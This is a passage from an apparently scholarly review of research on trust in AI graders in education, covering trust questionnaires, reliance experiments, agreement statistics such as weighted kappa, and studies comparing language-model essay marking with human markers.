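TRAIT-Ed (Trust in AI-based Technology in Education) is a version for schoolteachers. Gatongi, Debbagh Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers’ Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology*, combined it with a questionnaire about teaching skills and gave the combined questionnaire to 121 teachers before and after a two-day workshop. The trust part covers working alongside AI to improve teaching, the benefits of AI, and reasons for not trusting an AI's diagnosis. The combined questionnaire had 52 items,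 and the researchers removed 21 of them to improve the fit.

That is a small sample for so many items. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for about 20 responses per estimated quantity, whereas this study had just over two teachers per item. Removing the worst-fitting items also usually improves the fit, so the shorter version needs testing on other teachers.

Gatongi and colleagues checked the trust scores against teachers' ratings of their own competence, but people may not judge their own competence well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores. The average correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so self-ratings explained almost none of the differences in performance. All three studies came from one research programme. In a separate study of 288 teachers, the correlations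 between self-rated and tested skills ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. This evidence concerns knowledge of AI, not trust or teaching skill, but it is reason for caution when one self-report is the only support for another.

Üstün and colleagues compared trust scores with records from outside the questionnaire and found no significant relation to students' grades or to how often they engaged with "the system". The system seems to be the university's learning platform, since the records count log-ins and the use of course materials. The result therefore does not show whether students who trust AI more also use it more, and there was little reason to expect them to get better grades or be more active on the platform.

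| Scale | People in the validation | What researchers compared the scores with |
|---|---|---|
| 12-item scale from 2000 (Scharowski and colleagues' test) | 1,485 US adults | Videos of good and bad AI, emotions, a second trust scale |
| Three-item short form (McGrath and colleagues) | About 180 US adults | Descriptions of good and bad AI, stated intention to follow advice |
| Nazaretsky and colleagues | 665 students | Perceived usefulness and readiness |
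| TRAIT-Ed (Gatongi and colleagues) | 121 teachers | Self-rated teaching competence |
| Üstün and colleagues | 837 students | Grades and activity on the learning platform |

None of these comparisons involves reliance, in which a person receives advice and accepts or rejects it. The three-item form comes closest, but even there the advice was imaginary. A school therefore could not use the scales to estimate how many wrong marks its teachers would leave unchanged, though they may still be useful for measuring attitudes.

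The education scales also ask about AI in general. A teacher's answers may reflect a chatbot used for lesson planning, and the same teacher might view essay-marking software quite differently. In Lee and See's terms, the questions lack specificity.

In *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Nazaretsky and colleagues' trust questionnaire to students who were also rating feedback on their own work. Questionnaire scores did not significantly predict how students rated the feedback. Students who thought educational AI was more useful rated AI as a more credible provider of feedback, but the items on intention to trust did not predict these credibility ratings. The analysis included 82 students, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

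### When a rating predicts the next decision

An experiment that measured trust with a single question gives stronger evidence that stated trust predicts reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

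Srinivasan and Thomason looked at the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. They grouped these by the trust rating the participant gave after the previous problem and calculated how often people at each rating switched to the AI's answer. The correlation between rating and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment.

Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. So higher trust ratings went with more acceptance of the AI's diagnoses here, whether they were right or wrong.

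However, the very high correlations are for group averages, and predicting one person's next decision is much harder. Suppose people switch 30% of the time when their rating is 3, 50% when it is 5 and 70% when it is 7, with equal numbers of people at each rating. The ratings then have a correlation of 1 with the three averages but only about 0.33 with individual decisions, because many people with low ratings switch and many with high ratings do not.

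Conditions also favoured a close match between participants' answers and their decisions. The question was about the specific AI and task, participants had just seen whether the AI was right, and they made their next decision moments later. None of these conditions holds for a general questionnaire that teachers complete at the start of term.

Even with constant feedback, the ratings depended on more than the AI's record. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict them from what had happened in the session, such as how often the AI had been right in the last five problems. Their best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings of new participants. People who watch an AI perform similarly apparently trust it to different degrees.

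The ratings were still useful. In one experiment, participants had help from a language model. Half of them also saw an argument for the model's answer when their trust was below 5, or for a different answer when it was above 8. When trust was low, these participants rejected 44% of the model's right answers, compared with 65% for those who saw no arguments. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56%. Each group had only 30 people. But in related experiments with the simulated AI, showing such explanations on every problem generally helped less than showing them only when trust was low or high, which suggests that the ratings identified when people needed them.

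### Relying on AI while trusting it less

Other evidence points to a wide gap between trust and reliance. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human-written and AI-written explanations of electrical engineering. Some explanations were wrong, and the labels were sometimes missing or swapped. The students generally considered teaching assistants and instructors more trustworthy than AI, but reported turning to AI more often.

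The students' reasons had little to do with accuracy. They worried about looking incompetent to a teaching assistant or taking up the assistant's time, whereas they could use AI at any hour without being judged. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes, said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

Interviews with eight volunteers cannot show how common this is, and Pal and colleagues did not observe the students' normal study habits. The students were also describing how often they consult a chatbot, whereas participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment all had to see the AI's answer and could choose only whether to accept it. A student who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and checks every answer uses it heavily but hardly relies on it to be right. The interviews are therefore compatible with the experiment.

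The same distinction applies to marking. If a school switches on an AI grader for every class, teachers see its marks whether or not they trust it. Their trust could influence only whether they change those marks and, as with the Greek teachers, a low rating does not guarantee closer checking.

Trust questionnaires therefore measure something different from reliance, and comparing the two can help explain why people defer. If teachers in one school report very little trust in an AI grader but almost never change its marks, a researcher should look for time pressure or unhelpful rules before trying to persuade them to be more sceptical.

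### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

Asking people to rate their trust might make them think harder about the advice, which would distort an experiment's results. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this on the science questions by comparing participants who rated their trust after each problem with others who did not.

| | Rated their trust | Did not rate their trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 48.6% | 49.9% |
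| Accepted wrong advice | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Rejected right advice | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Final answers correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |

The differences are small, and there is no sign that the rating did much, but the experiment could not detect a modest effect. If each group had 30 people, as in the main experiments, there would have been roughly 390 disagreements per group. Even if every decision were independent, the switching rate among people who gave ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than among those who did not. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

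The result also applies to one quick rating after a decision. Rating 12 statements about deception, harm and reliability before marking might well make teachers check more carefully, and McGrath and colleagues note that a long scale may influence how people work with an AI. It is safer to ask about trust afterwards, as Goulas and colleagues did with the Greek teachers.

### Telling students who wrote the feedback

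Ratings can also change when people learn that an AI produced something. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 91 psychology students at University College London and included 82 in the analysis. Each student saw three pieces of feedback on their own answer to a statistics problem. One was by a teaching assistant, one was by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third was the teaching assistant's feedback revised by Claude.

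Students first rated the feedback without knowing who had written it. They then guessed which of the three pieces came from the AI, learned the answer and rated everything again. Of the 82 students, 32 (39%) identified the AI's feedback, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | AI | Teaching assistant | Teaching assistant, revised by AI |
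|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, source hidden | 4.12 | 3.17 | 4.03 |
| Usefulness, source known | 4.03 | 3.25 | 3.99 |
| Objectivity, source hidden | 4.11 | 3.31 | 4.07 |
| Objectivity, source known | 4.01 | 3.39 | 4.08 |
| Genuineness, source hidden | 4.11 | 3.19 | 3.82 |
| Genuineness, source known | 3.67 | 3.32 | 3.84 |

Students preferred the AI's feedback when they did not know its source, and on average they still preferred it when they did. Knowing the source reliably lowered only its rating for genuineness, by 0.44 points. Genuineness here meant "authentic" and "sincere", and a student may reasonably decide that a program cannot be sincere and still value its advice just as much. Ratings did not fall for the feedback that an AI had revised, perhaps because students were content as long as a person had been involved.

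Zhang and colleagues also asked students how credible each provider was, meaning how trustworthy, reliable and ethical. Teaching assistants averaged 4.18 and AI averaged 3.28, a very large difference, while the combination of the two averaged 4.04. Yet the same students rated the AI's feedback on their own work as more useful and objective than the teaching assistant's.

The two ratings are compatible because they measure different things. Students rated three lines of text they had just read, and they also rated a kind of provider, including everything they had heard about its mistakes and its use of data. A researcher who asked only about credibility would conclude that students wanted human feedback, and one who showed them only unlabelled feedback would conclude the opposite.

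Students who had used AI for longer in their studies rated all the providers as more credible, while those who had used it for longer in general rated them as less credible. The reason is unclear, but the difference suggests that "experience with AI" is too broad to treat as a single characteristic.

The preference for AI feedback may not apply elsewhere, because each teaching assistant had to comment on about 30 students' work, and Claude had the model answer to a problem with one correct solution. Zhang and colleagues based their study on an earlier one by Nazaretsky and others, which found that students preferred human feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the human feedback in their own study may have been weaker than in the earlier one.

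Thomas, Yildirim-Erbasli and Hariharan (2026), in *Exploring Undergraduate Students' Perceptions of AI vs. Human Scoring and Feedback*, showed 159 undergraduates at a Canadian university pieces of writing with both a score and feedback from either a person or ChatGPT-4. The students gave their views of AI marking before and after learning which had marked the writing. Like the London students, they often guessed the source wrongly.

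Exposure to the AI significantly reduced students' confidence in AI scoring. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar loss of confidence in people who had watched an algorithm make errors, but it is less clear what these students had seen. An essay score has no correct answer to compare it with, so they may have disagreed with the mark or simply disliked discovering that no person had given it. Thomas and colleagues report no effect sizes in their conference abstract, so the drop could be large or slight.

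Students who had misidentified the marker generally came away with more favourable views than those who had identified it correctly, unless the marker was a person, in which case their views were more negative. Perhaps students who mistake an AI's marking for a person's are impressed when they find out, but this is only a guess without the size of the effect or the number of students in each group.

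Neither study recorded what students did next. A student might call a comment less genuine after learning that an AI wrote it, but still correct the error it pointed out.

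## How accurate AI graders are compared with teachers

Whether a person overtrusts an AI grader depends on how accurate it is. The London students who rated Claude's feedback above a teaching assistant's may have been right, and so may the Greek teachers who rated an AI below a colleague. Essays have no true mark, so researchers judge accuracy against human marks, and what counts as accurate depends on whose marks they choose.

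### Whose mark counts as correct

The cheapest standard for judging an AI grader is the mark that one teacher gave. A study that uses it can show how closely the AI matches the teacher, but not that the AI marks better, because every difference counts as the AI's mistake. If a tired teacher gives 5 to an essay worth 7, an AI that correctly gives it 7 appears to be two points out.

Suppose the teacher's errors have a typical size of *s*, the AI's have a typical size of *t*, and the errors are independent. The average squared gap between their marks is then *s*² + *t*². Measured against the teacher's marks, even a flawless AI (*t* = 0) would appear to have a typical error of *s*, and the teacher would appear to have none.

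A second, independent marker makes it possible to compare the AI's accuracy with a person's. If the typical size of the errors is *s* for the first marker, *u* for the second and *t* for the AI, the average squared gap from the first marker's marks is *s*² + *u*² for the second marker and *s*² + *t*² for the AI. So if the AI's marks are closer to the first marker's than the second marker's are, *t* is smaller than *u*, and the AI is more accurate than the second marker. This no longer follows if the AI has picked up the first marker's habits, for example from scripts that person marked.

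The average of several markers' scores is a better standard than one person's mark, because individual errors partly cancel out. With four equally accurate and independent markers, the typical error of the average is half that of one marker. Averaging does not remove errors that all the markers share, such as favouring long essays. Exam boards usually rely instead on a senior examiner's mark, which has authority but is still the judgement of one person or a few.

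Whichever standard researchers use, agreement with it does not show why the AI gave a particular mark. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, sets out four possible relations between automated and human marks. Automated marks may predict human ones, complement them by capturing some qualities better and others worse, replicate them with all their flaws, or improve on them. Agreement alone supports only prediction, since a program might match examiners by methods that have nothing to do with good writing. Saying that an AI is more accurate than a teacher is a claim of improvement, so it needs more evidence.

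### Agreement, correlation and weighted kappa

Suppose a teacher and two AI graders mark the same five essays out of ten.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Grader A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Grader B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Grader A scores every essay two points too high. Grader B is right on average but scores the weakest essay too high and the strongest too low.

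The agreement rate is the share of scripts on which two marks match, either exactly or within a stated margin. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, and reaches 1 when they do so perfectly. Adding two points to every mark does not change it. Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more than small ones and allows for chance. In its usual form,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for the same script) / (average squared gap between marks paired at random).

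A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Grader A's average squared gap is 4, and the average for random pairs is 12, so its kappa is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average size of the gap | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Average mark compared with the teacher's | 2 points higher | The same |

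Researchers commonly describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, so Grader A qualifies even though every one of its marks is wrong. Grader B is closer to the teacher on a typical essay but has a lower correlation and kappa. Subtracting two points from every mark would make Grader A match the teacher exactly, but no adjustment to Grader B's marks could do the same, because it gave a 5 to essays that the teacher marked 4, 5 and 6.

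### How often trained examiners agree

Human markers do not always match the standard, so an AI grader can be as accurate as they are without always matching it. The most detailed figures for England are in *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), published by Ofqual. Exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into the work that other examiners mark on screen. The examiners do not know which answers these are, so the boards can compare two independent marks.

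Rhead and her or his colleagues' data set had about 16.4 million such comparisons from the summer exams of 2017.

 

Rhead and colleagues calculated the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would have produced. For whole qualifications, this probability ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one English language and literature qualification. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* gives about 74% for economics and 56% for history from the same research. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95% chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

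Calling the rest "wrong" would be too strong because, as Rhead and colleagues point out, some answers have more than one legitimate mark, while the boards record only one. The probabilities also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are, since a difference of two marks matters more when a grade is only five marks wide. For single questions worth six marks, markers in international studies matched exactly 46% to 75% of the time and came within one mark 87% to 98% of the time. Examiners in England had similar rates of agreement.

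On these figures, an AI that gave the definitive grade half the time would be about as accurate as examiners in English language and literature and far less accurate than them in mathematics. However, the figures describe trained examiners whom the boards monitor and can stop from marking. Ordinary teachers marking their own pupils may well be less consistent, but this research did not test them. The figures are also getting old, and according to Sherwood in the magazine SecEd, Ofqual has published them only once.

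Some studies compare how closely AI graders agree with human raters and how closely the raters agree with each other on the same scripts. In Hua, Jiao and Song's *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), two certified raters scored emails by 30 American students of Chinese. The raters' weighted kappa with each other was 0.87. GPT-4o's was 0.86 with one rater and 0.90 with the other, while Gemini 1.5's was only about 0.45. GPT-4o was about as close to each rater as they were to each other, though 30 short texts are too few to show that it was better than either. One of the raters also wrote the models' instructions, in some cases using scripts that rater had scored as examples.

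### Essays at university

For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a team led from Cambridge gave 761 psychology essays to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. 125 students at three British universities had written the essays for real assessments. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, kept the best, and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. They compared the combined marks with the official ones.

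| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap (out of 100) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

OpRaise judged that agreement at Cambridge was close to the level expected between two human markers, and that agreement at the other two universities was lower. But the team had no second, independent human mark for each essay, so it could not measure how much of the disagreement was the AI's error. The results may also slightly overstate how well the models did, because the final comparison included the essays used to choose the instructions.

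The models agreed with one another much more than with the human markers, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. This does not show that the models marked more accurately than the humans. OpRaise suggests that they agreed because they rewarded the same features of the writing, whether or not the essays were good. They gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider range of words, though these features had almost no relation to the human marks.

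*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays, each already marked by one academic. The AI's average mark ranged from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it, depending on the model and the instructions. The AI gave some essays 24 points fewer than the academic did, and others 21 more. Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without feedback, improved their marking only modestly and inconsistently.

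Kay and colleagues' estimates suggest that the AI barely separated weaker essays from better ones. Its expected mark was about 66 for an essay that the academic marked at 50, and about 67 for one marked at 80. The paper concludes, more favourably, that the models broadly recognised better and weaker essays but compressed the range.

Cardiff University announced the study under the title *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), a stronger conclusion than the design supports. Each essay had one human mark, so the study shows that the AI disagreed with the original marker, but not which of them was wrong. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the AI with a consensus of several markers.

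OpRaise also found that the AI pulled marks towards the middle. The spread of the models' marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 of the spread of human marks, depending on the model and university. Even a flawless grader's marks would be less spread out than human marks, because human marks vary with markers' errors as well as with essay quality. If errors account for a third of the variance in human marks, a flawless grader's spread would be 0.82 of the human one (the square root of two thirds). To explain the lowest figure, 0.47, errors would have to account for 78% of the variance, which is hard to believe, so the AI probably caused most of the compression at that end.

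### Handwritten exam answers

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System for Handwritten University Exams* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested AI marking of handwritten exams. AlGhamdi, who taught a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia, gave scanned exam papers to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude Opus 4.6 read files and carry out long tasks by itself. Claude Code graded 60 papers in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi had already marked 20 of them without seeing the AI's marks.

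The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97, but the AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks out of 20 too high. Grader A had the same fault to a greater degree. Agreement depended on the type of question. The marks matched on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers, 59% to 65% of written answers and 55% of drawings. On two questions about screen refresh rates, weighted kappa was only 0.26 and 0.15, because the AI gave credit for correct definitions that did not address the question.

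These figures are probably too favourable, because the published statistics use marks that were revised after the comparison. AlGhamdi re-examined disagreements of half a mark or more, raised eight human marks to match the AI's and overrode seven of the AI's marks. The eight changes may have corrected errors that the AI helped to catch, but AlGhamdi knew the AI's marks when making them, so some could reflect deference.

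In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark physics exam questions, essays and plots. They concluded that the validity of AI marking depends on how far explicit criteria determine the mark. AlGhamdi's results fit this pattern, since agreement was nearly perfect where an answer key determined the mark and weaker where the marker had to use judgment.

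### Harsh models, lenient models and new versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance, then tested 12 models on 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000. The other 1,400 were American school essays, each marked by two trained raters.

On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave marks 30 points higher than the human marks on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave marks 189 points lower. All 12 models' correlations with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a model by its correlation would not see this 219-point difference in severity. On the American essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models ranged from 15% to 33% of the marking scale, while the two trained raters' averages differed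 by 1% or less.

Severity also changes with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 147 points lower than the human graders did, but it was too generous on AlGhamdi's exam. Severity can also change with a software update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, although their correlations with human marks were almost the same. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms, its pupils would seem to have got much worse at writing.

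Schools can correct some of this by having people mark a sample of essays and adjusting the AI's marks to match. Using a sample of 100 reduced the models' typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. The adjustment corrects marks that are too low overall, but not unusual errors on particular essays. Having the same model mark an essay several times does not correct those errors, because it makes the marks more consistent but not more accurate.

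Two trained raters scored the American essays, and the gap between their scores is a human benchmark for the models that one teacher's marks cannot provide.

| American essay set | Typical gap between the two trained raters | Typical error of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Set 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Set 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| Set 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

The best model beat the benchmark only on set 8, which consists of long narrative essays, and only narrowly. Picking the best of 11 models after seeing the results also favours the AI. But Sunkavalli limited the models' answers to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) each, and they might have done better with more room to reason before marking.

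Sunkavalli also used the two raters to test whether the models really pull marks towards the middle or only appear to because of human error. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rater's mark and compared the models' marks with the other rater's. The models still compressed the marks on two of the four sets, but not on set 2, and on set 8 they exaggerated the differences.

### Where "AI is more accurate than a teacher" holds

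The claim that AI graders are more accurate than teachers is closest to true for answers with a fixed key, such as multiple choice. A machine that reads the answer correctly will always follow the key, whereas a tired teacher may not. This advantage is small, though, and a language model can lose it by misreading handwriting. AlGhamdi had to correct a mark after Claude misread a crossed-out choice.

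The statement was false on three of Sunkavalli's four sets of essays marked by trained raters to a shared standard, at least for the models and instructions used. The GPT-4o result for students' emails and New Zealand's agreement figures suggest that some systems can roughly match human markers on short, standardised writing, but neither shows that they are better.

Whether AI marks university essays as accurately as a human marker is untested. OpRaise and Kay et al. both found large disagreements between AI and human marks, which is a good reason not to let these models mark alone, but neither team could compare the AI with a second human marker on the same essays. None of these studies compared an AI with ordinary schoolteachers using a panel's marks as the standard, either. A teacher who is sure that an AI marks essays better than a colleague would therefore be trusting it more than the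 evidence justifies, even if later research proved the teacher right.

Later research may do so, because none of these studies tested the strongest current models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as the top three on its general index. These models may well mark better than their predecessors, but a higher general ranking is not evidence that they do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was newer than Sonnet 4.5, but its marks were much further from the human ones.

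## What an answer to "Is the AI more accurate than a teacher?" can show

A teacher who answers yes to "Is the AI more accurate than a teacher?" is reporting a belief about relative accuracy, which may be true for a multiple-choice test and false for an essay. Researchers cannot tell whether that belief is overtrust until they have measured how accurate both the AI and the teachers are.

The answer does not measure trust either. A student can think that an AI marks accurately and still not want it to mark their finals. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, found a small gap of this kind. They had an AI grade 155 introductory computing students' written explanations of short programs. They told 81 of the students, chosen at random, how accurate the grader had been on earlier students' answers and that it was about as accurate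 as human graders.

Afterwards, students rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The informed students agreed more strongly that they had received accurate grading (0.90 versus 0.59) but were no more willing to let the AI grade their exams (0.78 versus 0.84). The difference in perceived accuracy was the only significant one among nine statements, so it could be due to chance.

The answer shows even less about reliance, because reliance is a behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but that neither kind of advice changed their behavior when they had incentives.

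### Which AI, which teacher, which task

A respondent has to fill in several blanks before answering, and different people will fill them in differently.

Respondents could take "the AI" to mean the school's marking software, the chatbot on their phone or something from a news story. Which one they have in mind matters a lot, because some models give much lower marks than others for the same work.

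"A teacher" is just as vague. A pupil may think of their own teacher, while a parent may think of one who marked their child unfairly years ago. A teacher might think of an average colleague, the best marker they know or themselves. They could consistently believe that the AI is more accurate than the average colleague but not more accurate than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues argued that people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing it with themselves, so a question about "a teacher" may not capture the comparison that matters most.

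A respondent may also answer yes because of a low opinion of people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of how users judge automated content moderation, found that people who distrusted other humans tended to think better of machines. A respondent who thinks the AI is right on 80 scripts in 100 and a teacher on 70 would answer yes, but so would one who thinks the AI is right on 60 and a teacher on 40. The second respondent has a low opinion of both, especially teachers.

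If the question names no task, respondents must average over all the kinds of work a teacher marks, and nobody knows how much weight they give each kind. A respondent who thinks of multiple-choice tests will probably favour the AI more than one who thinks of essays.

"Accurate" also needs a standard. It could mean matching a senior examiner, giving the same mark every time, rewarding the qualities the respondent values, often being exactly right, or never being far off. Grader A and Grader B in the previous section each did better on some measures, so which one is "more accurate" depends on how the school intends to use the marks.

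Questions about accuracy can even differ in what they ask people to rate. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, surveyed students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where either automatic tests or an AI examiner graded each programming exercise. Before the first exercise, students expecting the automatic tests gave higher accuracy ratings than students expecting the AI examiner. But the first group rated the accuracy of "the grade" and the second the accuracy of "the feedback". As Sarne and colleagues point out, the difference in ratings may reflect this difference in wording rather than the grading methods.

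Respondents who know little about AI grading may rely on a general idea of machines. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged how confident a robot or another person was in its decisions. They rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, although the two had performed identically. A respondent who has never seen an AI grader's record may well mistake apparent confidence for accuracy.

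### How published questions handle the comparison

Researchers have worded comparisons between people and machines in many ways, and small differences change what an answer means.

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka who were trying out an AI lesson-planning tool. The teachers rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "I trust AI recommendations as much as I trust recommendations from a fellow teacher." A second statement replaced the fellow teacher with "an expert". Using both is sensible because it shows how far the answer depends on who the human is.

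The words "as much as" make answers to this item hard to interpret. A teacher who trusts the AI less than a colleague should disagree, but so should one who trusts it more. Disagreement therefore doesn't show which adviser the teacher prefers. A teacher who has little faith in either can agree strongly, so high agreement is compatible with low trust in AI.

On the Human-Computer Trust scale, reprinted in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), respondents rate whether a system's advice is as good as "a highly competent person could produce". This is a higher standard than a fellow teacher, and someone could reject the statement and still think the system better than most people who do the job. Agreement with the two items is therefore not comparable, even for the same software.

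The Bar-Ilan students were asked "who is best suited to assess programming exercises in the course?" The options were the automatic tests, the AI system, or a combination of the two, with no option for a teacher. That was reasonable for a course choosing between two kinds of software, but a headline reporting how many students thought AI "best suited" to assess their work would mislead readers who didn't know that teachers weren't an option.

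*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) includes a question closer to comparative accuracy: "Which of the following entities do you consider more prone to making mistakes/errors?" People could choose "a human" or "a machine (e.g. algorithm, AI, computer program, ...)". The questionnaire has a separate question about which they would prefer as their auditor, and this separates accuracy from preference. But "a machine" covers everything from a pocket calculator to a language model, and people could not answer that the two were equally error-prone or that they didn't know.

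The students in Orgill and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to weigh accuracy against speed. They rated whether they would "rather wait for a week to get human grading feedback" than get the AI's at once. A student who thinks people grade better might still not want to wait a week. Orgill and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for the AI's instant feedback, but the averages were −0.02 and −0.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, which is almost exactly neutral. The answers varied widely, so students seem to have been divided.

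Scales for the machine heuristic consist of comparisons like these. An early version in *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, had three statements:

- that machines are more objective than humans
- that they make better ethical decisions than humans
- that their decisions do not harm others

Answers to the three questions were only weakly correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.56, which implies an average correlation of about 0.3). So someone who thinks machines are more objective than people may not think they are wiser.

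Yang and Sundar built their newer scale more carefully, drawing the items partly from what 270 people wrote in an open-ended survey. Researchers can also tie the heuristic to one task, as *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did with seven items such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs". A version for schools would name the subject and the kind of work, but it would still not specify which AI and which humans are being compared.

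### Rating the AI alone and comparing it with a person

People can rate an AI grader highly and still think a person grades better. *Humanizing AI Grading* (Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté, 2026) studied 27 students on a programming course whose teaching assistants had already graded their final projects. The researchers had ChatGPT grade the same projects with the same rubric, then sent students its grading with a survey. On a five-point scale, students rated the AI's grading 4.2 for fairness and 4.03 for trust. Yet 60% thought the teaching assistants' feedback was fairer and 55% trusted it more, even though the AI generally gave them higher grades.

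The two results do not conflict. Suppose ten students all rate the AI's fairness at 4. If six of them would give the teaching assistant a 5 and the other four a 3, then 60% think the teaching assistant fairer, while the AI has a perfectly good average. A researcher who collected only the ratings would conclude that students were happy with AI grading, and one who collected only the comparisons would conclude that they wanted a person. (With 27 students, 60% is about 16 people, so the majority itself could be chance.)

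Other surveys of students whose work an AI had graded contain the same two kinds of question. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) covers two sections of a mathematics course. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) and *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) cover computing courses.

| Survey | Students | AI grading rated by itself | AI compared with a person |
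|---|---|---|---|
| Riahi and colleagues | 27 | Fairness 4.2 and trust 4.03 out of 5 | 60% found teaching assistants fairer |
| *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* | 301 | 60% and 61% found the feedback accurate | 52% and 53% preferred a teaching assistant |
| *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* | 49 | 45% found the feedback helpful | None found it better than human evaluation |
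| *Beyond Unit Tests* | 7 | 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 | Preference for AI over manual grading 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 |

In the mathematics course, some students must have found the AI's feedback accurate but still preferred a teaching assistant. In the first section, these two groups made up 60% and 52% of students, so at least 12% were in both. They may have thought the teaching assistant was even more accurate, or they may have wanted something other than accuracy. Their comments mentioned misread handwriting, thin explanations and strictness over partial credit.

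The comparison does not always favour the human grader. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, seven volunteers from a class of 24 leaned towards AI grading, though less strongly than their other ratings would suggest. A sample that small and self-selected is weak evidence.

None of these surveys randomly assigned students to a format, and only Riahi and colleagues asked about the same quality in both formats. In the other three, students rated accuracy or helpfulness and then stated an overall preference, so the quality being judged changed along with the format. The size of the format's effect is therefore unknown. Still, a survey that reports only people's ratings of an AI grader cannot show whether they think it is better than a teacher.

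### The same answer at different schools

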